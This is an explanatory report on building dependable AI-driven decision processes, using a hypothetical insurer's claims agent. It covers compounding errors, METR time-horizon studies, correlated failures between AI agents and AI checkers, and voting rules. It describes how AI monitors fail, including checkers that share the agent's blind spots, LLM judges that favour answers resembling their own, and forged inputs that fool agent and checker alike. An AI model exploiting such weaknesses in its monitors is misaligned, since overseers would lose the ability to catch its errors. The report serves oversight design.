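# Independent checks and limits on autonomy in AI-driven decision processes

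## AI-driven decision processes and how their errors build up

In an AI-driven decision process, an AI system repeatedly receives information and makes a decision, which leads to an action and its effects. Examples include approving loans and removing posts from a website. Such a process differs from a single question to a chatbot mainly in volume. The system makes thousands of decisions, and most take effect before any person has read them. An error rate that would hardly matter in one conversation therefore regularly leads to wrong actions.

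A hypothetical insurer uses an agent, an AI system that acts through software tools, to handle its claims. The agent reads each claim, decides whether to pay it, and carries out the decision. It decides 10,000 claims a month and gets 2% of them wrong, so each month 200 customers either receive money the insurer doesn't owe them or are refused money it does.

The insurer can add a check, which is any step where a person or machine can stop or correct a decision. A check's miss rate is the share of wrong decisions it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of right decisions it stops. Suppose a clerk reads every decision before the insurer pays, with a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The clerk stops 180 of the 200 wrong decisions. The other 20 are escapes, which are errors by the agent that pass every check. The clerk also stops 490 of the 9,800 right decisions, so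 nearly three in four of the 670 stopped decisions were right. A second clerk with the same miss rate would cut the escapes from 20 to 2, but only if the two clerks' misses are independent.

### Chains of steps

Deciding a claim is itself a chain of steps. Among other steps, the agent has to find the version of the policy that was in force, read the repair estimate, compare the date of the damage with the period of cover, and subtract the excess. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the claim comes out right only when all *n* steps do, the chance of a right result is *pⁿ*. At 99% reliability per step, a 20-step claim comes out right 82% of the time and a 100-step claim 37%. With 20 steps per claim, the agent would get about 1,800 of the insurer's claims wrong each month. To reach the example's 2% error rate over 20 steps, it would need 99.9% reliability per step. To get 99% of 100-step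 claims right, it would need 99.99%.

If each step has a 1% chance of error, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time. A check after each step that catches and repairs 90% of errors raises this to 90%, because only one step in a thousand is then left with an error. In general, a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability [1 − *m*(1 − *p*)]ⁿ, where *p* is the chance that a step is correct and *m* is the share of errors the check misses. False alarms also accumulate. With a false alarm rate of 1%, checks after each of 100 steps will interrupt 63% of faultless runs at least once.

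This arithmetic assumes that all steps are equally hard, that a failure at one step does not affect the next, that every repair works, and that any uncaught error ruins the result. Real chains violate each of these assumptions. The formula can underestimate success because some errors are harmless, but it can also overestimate success when an early error makes later ones more likely. Failures may also be concentrated in particular tasks. If half the tasks carry no risk and the other half have a 2% failure rate per step, the average is 1% per step and 57% of 100-step tasks succeed. The simple formula gives 37% for the same average. The average failure rate per step is therefore not enough to distinguish this case from one in which every task carries the same risk.

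Errors across claims add up rather than multiply, because one wrong refusal does not affect the next claim. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, makes the same distinction in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it tracks its results. It counts solving a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The insurer's 10,000 claims are likewise 10,000 short chains, so the 200 errors a month become 2,400 a year.

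### The half-life model

METR has measured how AI agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It gives agents a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, estimates how long human experts need for each, and fits a curve of success against that human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. It measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, as agents usually work several times faster than the experts.

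*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that one number per agent explains most of this curve. The proposal uses the hazard rate from survival analysis, which here is the chance that an agent fails in the next minute of a task, given that it hasn't failed so far. Minutes are measured in human working time. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of success falls exponentially with task length, and the agent's 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. The horizon for any success rate *q* is the half-life multiplied by ln *q* / ln 0.5. This is about a third of the half-life for 80% success, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%.

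The constant-hazard model is equivalent to the chain of steps, but it doesn't require defining a step. An hour-long task can count as one piece of 60 minutes or six of ten, and the prediction is the same. Ord took the model's rough fit to METR's data as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks which must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best AI model, METR had found horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, compared with the 0.32 that a constant hazard predicts. Ord made no formal statistical comparison, and he noticed that people do not follow the rule. The human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which under a constant hazard implies 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate at that length was above 20%.

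Less than a year later, Ord changed his mind. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a second parameter, *k*, for how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant when *k* is 1, falls when *k* is below 1, and rises when *k* is above 1. As Ord reported in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), *k* was significantly below 1 for every AI model, near 0.6 for most of them, and about 0.37 for the human testers. Agents would then do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones. The worse performance on short tasks matters more to an insurer, whose tasks are short and who needs nearly all of them done correctly.

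The hazard may not fall during a task, because a mixture of tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but some are harder per minute than others. The hard tasks cause most of the curve's early drop and the easy ones form its long tail, so the average curve looks as if the hazard declines. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that such a mixture can produce the type of curve that METR fits, provided the curve is not too steep. Nine of the ten strongest models in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 data appear to meet that condition. When he simulated agents with a constant hazard on tasks of mixed difficulty, a Weibull fit returned a *k* of 0.53, slightly below the value of about 0.6 that Hamilton found for most agents.

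Repeated runs of the same task give more information about whether the hazard changes during a task. Under a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same difficulty per minute. The hazard is rising if two successes are more likely than that, and falling if they are less likely. Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no model for which the data clearly showed a falling hazard. The older of two data sets suggested a rising hazard for the five strongest models, but in the newer set that result disappears when the analysis is limited to tasks with directly measured human times. The work is a single-author preprint, and Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the derivation and drafting. The test also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one continued, which can't be checked with METR's data because no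 task appears in them at two lengths.

Still, METR's own description of its results supports the mixture explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Much of what looks like bad luck over a long task is therefore a fixed inability to do certain tasks. A second attempt may correct an occasional slip, but a claim of a kind the agent always gets wrong has to go to someone else.

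### Ability and reliability

The strongest agents can now do some very long tasks, but they are reliable only on much shorter ones. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 55 hours) for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* puts the 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes, while *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the writer Ramez Naam, puts it at 4 hours.

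Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore shortens the tasks a model can handle by a factor of about five. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a factor of four to six, with the 50% and 80% horizons both doubling about every 200 days. The gap has changed little since then, though this may be partly due to the method. METR (2026) explained in a note on the limits of time horizons that the fitted curve has only two parameters, so its top and bottom cannot be fitted separately, and better results on very hard tasks can even lower the 80% horizon.

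An 80% success rate would ruin an insurer. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, very short ones, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. What remains is extrapolation, and the models above disagree badly. Starting from a 50% horizon of 16 hours, they give:

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
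| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |

The 80% figures for Mythos Preview fall between the two columns. At 99%, the horizon depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. Ord noted that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as the type of curve METR uses, although both fit the data about equally well, and he called horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for these systems. If this is right, cutting a half-hour job into small pieces may improve reliability less than either column suggests. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated that an error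 in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction while hardly changing the doubling time.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work because they are self-contained, clearly specified and can be scored automatically. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), adds far longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continue to improve on tasks where a program can verify the answer but remain weaker on tasks that need judgement. The models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

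In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents complete on their own 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). If the chance of failure per hour were constant, as the half-life model assumes, doubling the task length would have cut success from 46% to 21%, so success falls more slowly than the model predicts. A mixture of easier and harder tasks could again be the reason, since success ranged from 79% for watching over training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI adds that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so the rise since March may not be due to better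 ability alone.

Naam used such company data to estimate the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Both are far below the three or four hours on METR's tasks. Part of the difference arises because METR uses the times of skilled people who are new to the task, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. But Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found that models fell short on real work. She tested six leading models on tasks from the daily work of her research institute, Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees.

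These figures make it unwise to assume that an agent that succeeds at a hard task will rarely fail at easier ones. They do not give the error rate of a claims agent, which an insurer would have to measure on its own claims.

### Four principles

Engineers and accountants had to build dependable processes from undependable parts long before AI, and four of their principles apply here.

- **Compare the system's output with an independent one.** Auditors have one person keep the books and another examine them, and designers of fault-tolerant computers run several machines on the same problem and compare the answers.
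- **Find errors quickly.** Control engineers measure what a machine is actually doing and feed the deviation back as a correction before it grows.
- **Let the system act alone only as far as the stakes allow.** Companies give a clerk authority to approve payments up to a fixed sum, and control engineers build in limits that a controller cannot exceed.
- **Put human judgement where a mistake could not be undone.** Research on pilots and plant operators has shown that people watch poorly over automation that rarely fails, which is a reason to save their attention for the decisions that most need it.

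## What makes a check independent

A second clerk cuts the insurer's undetected errors from 20 a month to two only if the two clerks' misses are unrelated. If both overlook the same 20 errors, the insurer pays a second salary and catches no more errors. The insurer can't tell from either clerk's own record which will happen.

Two parties are independent if neither is more likely to fail on a case when the other fails on it. A checker can therefore be independent of one party but not of another. A clerk who learned the policy from a faulty handbook will miss errors that colleagues picked up from the same handbook, but may catch the errors of someone trained elsewhere.

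Organisations usually settle for something easier to observe than statistical independence, such as a different team, vendor or model. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, defines an independent checker as one that is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that these separations are only proxies for statistical independence. Two companies can meet all three conditions yet license the same AI model and share its blind spots. The article is conceptual and reports no new experiment. It concerns AI systems that write, defend and test software, but its definitions apply equally well to claims.

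### Why separate parties fail together

In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained why even parties who never communicate tend to fail on the same cases. Their argument, which Ghanem restates for AI systems, starts from a single case *x*. Let *b*(*x*) be the probability that the agent gets the case wrong, and *t*(*x*) the probability that the check misses the error. If nothing else links the two on that case, an error occurs and escapes with probability *b*(*x*) × *t*(*x*). The escape rate of the whole process is the average of this product over all cases. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

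escape rate = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

Here E[*b*] is the agent's average error rate, E[*t*] is the check's average miss rate, and the covariance measures whether the two rates rise and fall together from case to case. People who assume independence multiply the two averages and leave out the covariance. That is safe if the check misses errors at the same rate on every kind of case. If some cases are hard for both the agent and the check, the covariance is positive and more errors escape than the product of the averages suggests.

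Suppose the insurer uses a second AI model as its check, and this model misses 20% of errors on average. If its misses were independent of the agent's errors, it would miss 40 of the agent's 200 errors. But 1,000 of the 10,000 claims are hard, perhaps because two policies overlap. The agent gets 120 of these wrong and only 80 of the other 9,000. The second model misses 92% of errors in the hard claims and 12% in the rest, which averages 20% over all claims. It therefore misses about 110 of the agent's errors in the hard claims and 10 in the rest. The total is 120, three times as many as if its misses were independent. This can happen even if the two models have nothing in common except which claims they find hard.

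The problem is worse when the agent and its checker have the same training. Ghanem argues that a model tends to produce flaws that look normal to it, and that they will look normal to such a checker too. The checker is therefore weak on the same cases as the agent, even those a third party would find easy.

The covariance can also be negative. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that when two checks use methods that are error-prone on different cases, they can fail together less often than if their failures were independent. For example, a model that reads handwriting well but adds badly would pair well with a program that adds perfectly but can't read handwriting. Hiring two separate teams doesn't produce this effect if both choose the same method.

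### The coincident-failure ratio

The coincident-failure ratio is the observed escape rate divided by the rate that independence would predict. A ratio of 1 means the two parties fail independently, and a ratio above 1 means they fail together more often than that. Ghanem divides the check's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on errors seeded independently of the agent, which is equivalent and easier to measure. In the example, the second model misses 60% of the agent's errors and 20% of the seeded ones, so the ratio is 3.

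The ratio shouldn't be used to rank checks. A check with a 20% seeded miss rate can't have a ratio above 5, because at 5 it misses every error. A check that misses only 5% of seeded errors could have a ratio of 6 and still let just 60 of the 200 errors through, half as many as the second model. The insurer ultimately cares about the seeded miss rate multiplied by the ratio, which gives the share of errors that get through.

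To measure it, the insurer would collect claims whose right answers it knows and have someone plant errors in some of the decisions. It would mix these with wrong decisions that the agent really made and some right ones, then run the check on all of them. The ratio depends heavily on where the errors are planted. If they are spread evenly over all claims, the ratio is 3. If they are planted only in easy claims, the seeded miss rate is 12% and the ratio is 5. If 60% of them go into hard claims, matching the share of the agent's own errors that fall there, the seeded miss rate rises to 60% and the ratio falls to 1. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two models share no weakness beyond the difficulty of the cases, but the insurer would still have 120 escapes.

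Ghanem recommends measuring a separate ratio for each type of error, since a check can be independent of the agent on one type and not on another. Ghanem also recommends a new measurement whenever either model changes. The sample need not be huge at the insurer's error rate. With 200 of the agent's errors and 200 seeded ones, a measured ratio of 3 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.2 to 4. This approach does not work where failures are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify the assumption of independence for life-critical software, and that the arguments for assuming it without one were too weak.

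### Programs written separately

Engineers had good reason to hope that redundant programs would fail independently, because hardware often does. Two pumps wear out at different times, so a spare is worth having. In 1978, Chen and Avizienis proposed relying on the same independence in software through N-version programming, in which several teams write a program to the same specification, all the programs run, and the majority answer is used. But *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that design faults are not like wear, and that separately written programs may not fail independently.

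Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, who did not communicate, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 admission tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In their conclusion, which the newsletter editor Jack Ganssle quotes, Knight and Leveson reject independence at the 99% confidence level, though only for "the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment". Supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson accused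 some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs. They combined 23 models, spread over five agent products, with three programming languages, for a total of 69 attempts. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 admission tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Dividing 429 by 115 gives 3.7, which is the equivalent of the coincident-failure ratio for a whole group instead of a pair.

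Even 3.7 understates the overlap. One program failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined, so some of its failures would coincide with others' by chance. By a rough calculation from the published counts, that program accounts for about 85 of the 115 predicted coincidences. Within each language, the observed count was 419, against predictions of 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal.

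The number 419 recurs in all three languages, which suggests a single mistake, and the code contains one. Two of the specification's fifteen conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle that circle is much larger, so the program wrongly reports that the points don't fit. Programs from different vendors shared this mistake. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same agent product and 55% of pairs from different products.

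Voting still reduced the mean number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three, over all 17,296 possible trios. Much of the gain came from outvoting the one very bad program, which contributes 218 to the mean of 387. Voting could not correct the circle mistake when two members of a trio shared it, and the trios that failed at all averaged 416 failures. None of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input. An engineer who had known this beforehand would have done better to use one of them alone, but finding it out took a reference program and a million tests.

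The repetition used a single specification and one program per configuration. Two weeks later, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. After discarding programs that failed basic tests, they compared how often each pair failed the same tests with how often this would happen by chance. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance predicts, and 72% did on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Their calculation treats all tests within a category as equally hard, so some of this overlap comes from the ordinary difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described.

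Voting among three programs produced 43% of the improvement it would have produced if the programs had been independent, and voting among five produced 44%. When all the programs came from one model, these shares dropped to 27% and 24%, respectively. No combination beat the best single model.

Overlap in test results can understate the problem, because programs with the same fault can fail different tests. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most were based on the same misconception. They determined whether values on a grid were connected from overall quantities such as the grid's size, without checking where the values were.

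### Models that answer the same questions

Deciding a claim is closer to answering a question than to writing a program. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. They measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the average across pairs was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

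Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, but the two leaderboards differ on which factor mattered more. On the first leaderboard, sharing a company added about two percentage points of agreement, while a one-standard-deviation rise in either model's accuracy added more than five. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company added almost seven points, and the same rise in accuracy added only about one. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

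This measure is only partly useful to the insurer because it covers only cases in which both models are wrong and doesn't show how often that happens. If the only possible decisions are to pay or to refuse, two models that are both wrong always agree, so the insurer needs to know how often they are wrong on the same claim. The 60% figure matters more when there are many possible wrong answers, as in setting the amount of a payment, because two different wrong amounts would at least alert someone.

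*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that covers both parts. Raw agreement is misleading because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the difference by the largest value it could take. A score of zero means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so the researchers did not consider difficulty a significant cause of the trend.

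Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges favour models that resemble them. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. According to the answer key for the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Across nine judges, the preference for similar models remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A check with this preference is most lenient towards the errors it would have made.

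Tests from 2026 mostly confirm that models share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlate at 0.74 to 0.82. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models shared confident errors, but the sample was too small for statistical significance.

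The claim that errors converge as ability rises has less support. In the programs Nogueira and colleagues studied, stronger models failed in more distinct ways, while weak models failed alike because they made the same simple mistakes. Kohli found some support for convergence, because keeping only the best judge from each family made the panel slightly less independent, even allowing for its smaller size. Faulty answer keys are one possible reason for the conflict. If a key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong in the same way, and this happens more often to better models. Contest problems with tested reference solutions are less prone to this. The 130 models also all date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may not hold for the strongest current models.

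Choosing models from different vendors does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. Among Kohli's nine judges, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini had the most correlated errors, at 0.60. In the forecasting study, the same two vendors' models reached 0.74. Yet *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports only 0.12 for Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. The studies measured error differently and probably used different model versions. But an insurer that read only the last study would have paired Claude with Gemini for their independence, and would have got correlated errors on another task.

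### What two checkers can share

Ghanem lists six things that an AI system and its checker may have in common. The table applies them to invented claims.

| What both share | How both fail on a claim | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both learned an outdated depreciation rule from the same public texts | Hard to change, as vendors train on overlapping text |
| Model lineage | The checker is a retrained copy of the agent's model | A model with a different base |
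| Training procedure and vendor | Both learned to trust fluent, confident reports | Another vendor's model |
| Tools and context | Both receive the same misread scan of a repair estimate | A separate document reader and separate instructions |
| Method of checking | Both judge by impression whether a date falls within the cover | A program that compares the dates |
| Specification | Both apply an exclusion that the policy doesn't contain | A review by whoever is responsible for the rule |

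Rewording the instructions does the least to make checks independent. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, mixing prompt styles raised the benefit of a three-way vote from 41% to 44% of what independence would give, and mixing programming languages raised it from 37% to 44%. Mixing models raised it from 27% to 44%. The choice of models mattered even more, since the best pair reached 59%. Kohli likewise found that different wording hardly affected the correlation between judges, and that asking them to reason step by step increased it.

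Using a different kind of AI model as the checker does not necessarily make a check independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares specialised decision models with general language models as graders. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised model, and errors remained correlated with more capable versions. This may be partly because the grading instructions left some conventions unstated, but the data could not separate this from the effect of similar training.

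Shared tools are easier to overlook than shared models. If one program reads the scanned estimates for both the agent and the checker, a misread figure misleads both, however different their models are. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate parts fail together. This one is among the easiest to prevent, because the insurer controls its own document readers and can give the checker the original scan.

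Using a different method does the most to make a check independent. A program that compares the date of damage with the period of cover is not trained on text, so it does not share the agent's learned tendencies. Ghanem prefers such fixed rules and formal proofs wherever they exist, but identifies limited coverage as their weakness. If 60 of the agent's 200 errors are wrong dates or sums, a correct program working from the right figures catches all 60 but none of the other 140. Looking facts up is another way to check by a different method. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses panels of models that judge factual claims without a reference and miss the same false ones. When the models' agreement looks risky, its method sends the claim to be checked against sources.

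None of these measurements use cases chosen to defeat the check, but insurance claims include fraud. Ghanem reviews research showing that an input designed to deceive one AI model often deceives others with a similar structure. A fraudster who finds a forged invoice that the agent accepts can send it repeatedly. If the checker accepts it too, the ratio for fraudulent claims may be far higher than the ratio the insurer measured on honest claims.

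### Must the checker be a person?

People can fail together just as models can, so shared failures among models don't by themselves mean that a person has to check them. Knight and Leveson's 27 programmers failed together. People learn from the same textbooks, copy the same habits and find the same problems hard.

Ghanem replies that it matters whether the reviewer fails in the same cases as the agent, not whether people are independent of each other. People and models acquire their skills in different ways, so he expects their failures to overlap less than those of two models. His evidence, which is indirect, is that tiny changes to an image that reliably mislead image-recognition models affect people much less, and only when they have very little time to look.

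Two of the 2026 studies compare people with models, but neither measures how often a person misses a model's errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical error correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, compared with 0.77 for the three models. Kohli estimates that a panel of people is worth four to almost six independent votes, about twice as many as the models. That estimate favours people because the study treats the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer, so a misconception that most people share would count as correct.

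People and models also seem to find the same things hard. Kohli's models disagreed with each other somewhat more on the items that divided the human annotators. In the missile experiment, the students' shared faults were mostly in geometric calculations, and so were the coding agents' forty years later. One possible reason is that models learn from what people have written, so they could pick up common human mistakes.

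Whether a person is the better check therefore has to be measured, with the same planted errors as for any other pair. A clerk who misses half of all errors, independently of the agent, lets through 100 of the 200, fewer than the second model's 120. If tiredness raises the clerk's miss rate to 70%, 140 get through and the model is the better check. The clerk's independence also depends on forming a view before seeing the agent's answer. The arithmetic does not require a human checker, and a different method may do better than either the clerk or the second model.

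Even independent checks can miss an error in the specification. Suppose the policy allows 60 days to report storm damage, but the insurer's instructions allow only 30. The agent refuses a claim made on day 45, and the second model, the program that compares dates, and a clerk trained on those instructions all reach the same result. Ghanem argues that no check of individual decisions can find such an error, because each check compares the decision with the rule, and the rule is wrong. Someone with authority over the rule has to compare it with what the insurer promised its customers.

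## Comparing outputs: agreement, voting and disagreement

Suppose the insurer has a second AI agent decide every claim and compares the two results. If they differ, at least one agent is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. If they match, the agents may both be right, or they may have made the same mistake. A third agent lets the insurer follow the majority, which is right whenever at least two of the three agents are right.

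A deterministic check, which is a fixed program or proof that always gives the same result for the same input, needs no vote, but it settles only the property it tests. For example, a program can establish that the stated date of damage falls within the period of cover, but not that the damage happened on that date.

### Two sensors on the Boeing 737 MAX

Comparing two outputs can prevent an accident even when nobody knows which one is right. The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Its MCAS software, which pushed the nose down when that angle was too high, used only one sensor per flight. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on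 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

Comparing the two sensors would have exposed the fault on both flights. The software didn't need to identify which sensor was right, because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. Boeing's revised version compares their readings and switches MCAS off when they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. The accidents had other causes too, as MCAS could activate repeatedly and pilots knew little about it.

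Two sensors are enough if there is something safe to do when they disagree. A machine that can't do without the reading needs a third, so that two sensors can outvote a faulty one, but two sensors with the same fault can also outvote one that works. In 2014 two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at similar readings. The flight computers used their readings instead of those from the third sensor, which was working, and the aircraft descended steeply before the crew recovered it.

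### Either, both or two of three

If several clerks check each of the agent's decisions, the insurer has to choose how many objections are needed to stop a decision. The table assumes that each clerk has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and that the clerks fail independently.

| Stop the decision if | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Escapes, of 200 wrong decisions | Right decisions stopped, of 9,800 |
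|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single clerk objects | 10% | 5% | 20 | 490 |
| Either of two clerks objects | 1% | 9.75% | 2 | 956 |
| Both of two clerks object | 19% | 0.25% | 38 | 25 |
| Two of three clerks object | 2.8% | 0.7% | 6 | 71 |

Acting when either clerk objects removes most escapes but nearly doubles the false alarms, while waiting for both to object has the opposite effect. Requiring two of three clerks to object produces fewer escapes and fewer false alarms than relying on a single clerk, but the insurer must pay three salaries. For an insurer with two clerks, acting on either objection is worthwhile only if an escape costs more than about 26 times as much as a wrongly stopped decision, because it prevents 36 escapes but adds 931 false alarms.

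When the clerks' errors coincide, each rule loses the protection it was chosen for, and if they coincided completely, every row of the table would look like the first. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, compared voting rules using 174,384 votes by 28 language models, which approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions. They estimated each model's error rates on half of the items and tested the rules on the other half. Choosing the number of approvals according to the cost of each mistake reduced the average loss by 13% compared with a simple majority, even when the calculation assumed that errors were independent. Including the measured correlations between models reduced the loss by another 3 percentage points. An insurer that knows what its mistakes cost can therefore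 get most of this benefit before measuring any correlation between errors.

### Majority voting and shared errors

For an odd number *n* of independent voters, each wrong with probability *q*, the majority is wrong with probability

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *q*ᵏ(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

Here *k* is the number of wrong votes and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which voters cast them. For three voters the sum is 3*q*² − 2*q*³. If each is wrong 2% of the time, the majority is wrong 0.12% of the time, so the insurer would make 12 wrong decisions a month instead of 200. With five voters it would make fewer than one. Voting only helps if each voter is right more often than not. Three independent voters who are each wrong 60% of the time produce a wrong majority 65% of the time.

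Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to allow for common-cause failures. It assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures comes from a cause that makes all the parts fail at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. If β is 30% and each voter is wrong 2% of the time, the shared cause makes all three wrong on 0.6% of claims. The voters' independent errors, at a rate of 1.4% each, produce a wrong majority on about 0.06% more. The total is 0.66%, or 66 claims a month, and 60 of these are due to the shared cause and would remain even if more voters were added.

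The beta-factor model is crude because a shared cause need not make every voter fail. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine voters with a shared state in which each errs independently at a higher rate, *r*. In that state, adding voters makes a wrong majority almost certain if *r* is above one half, but enough voters can overcome the higher error rate if *r* is below one half.

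The same average correlation can therefore lead to very different error rates after voting. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives an example in which each AI sample is wrong on 5.5% of ledger transactions and the correlation between samples is 0.12. If the correlation comes entirely from a cause that makes all the samples fail together, an error rate of 0.7% remains however many samples vote. The paper's general bound for the same figures is 3.1%.

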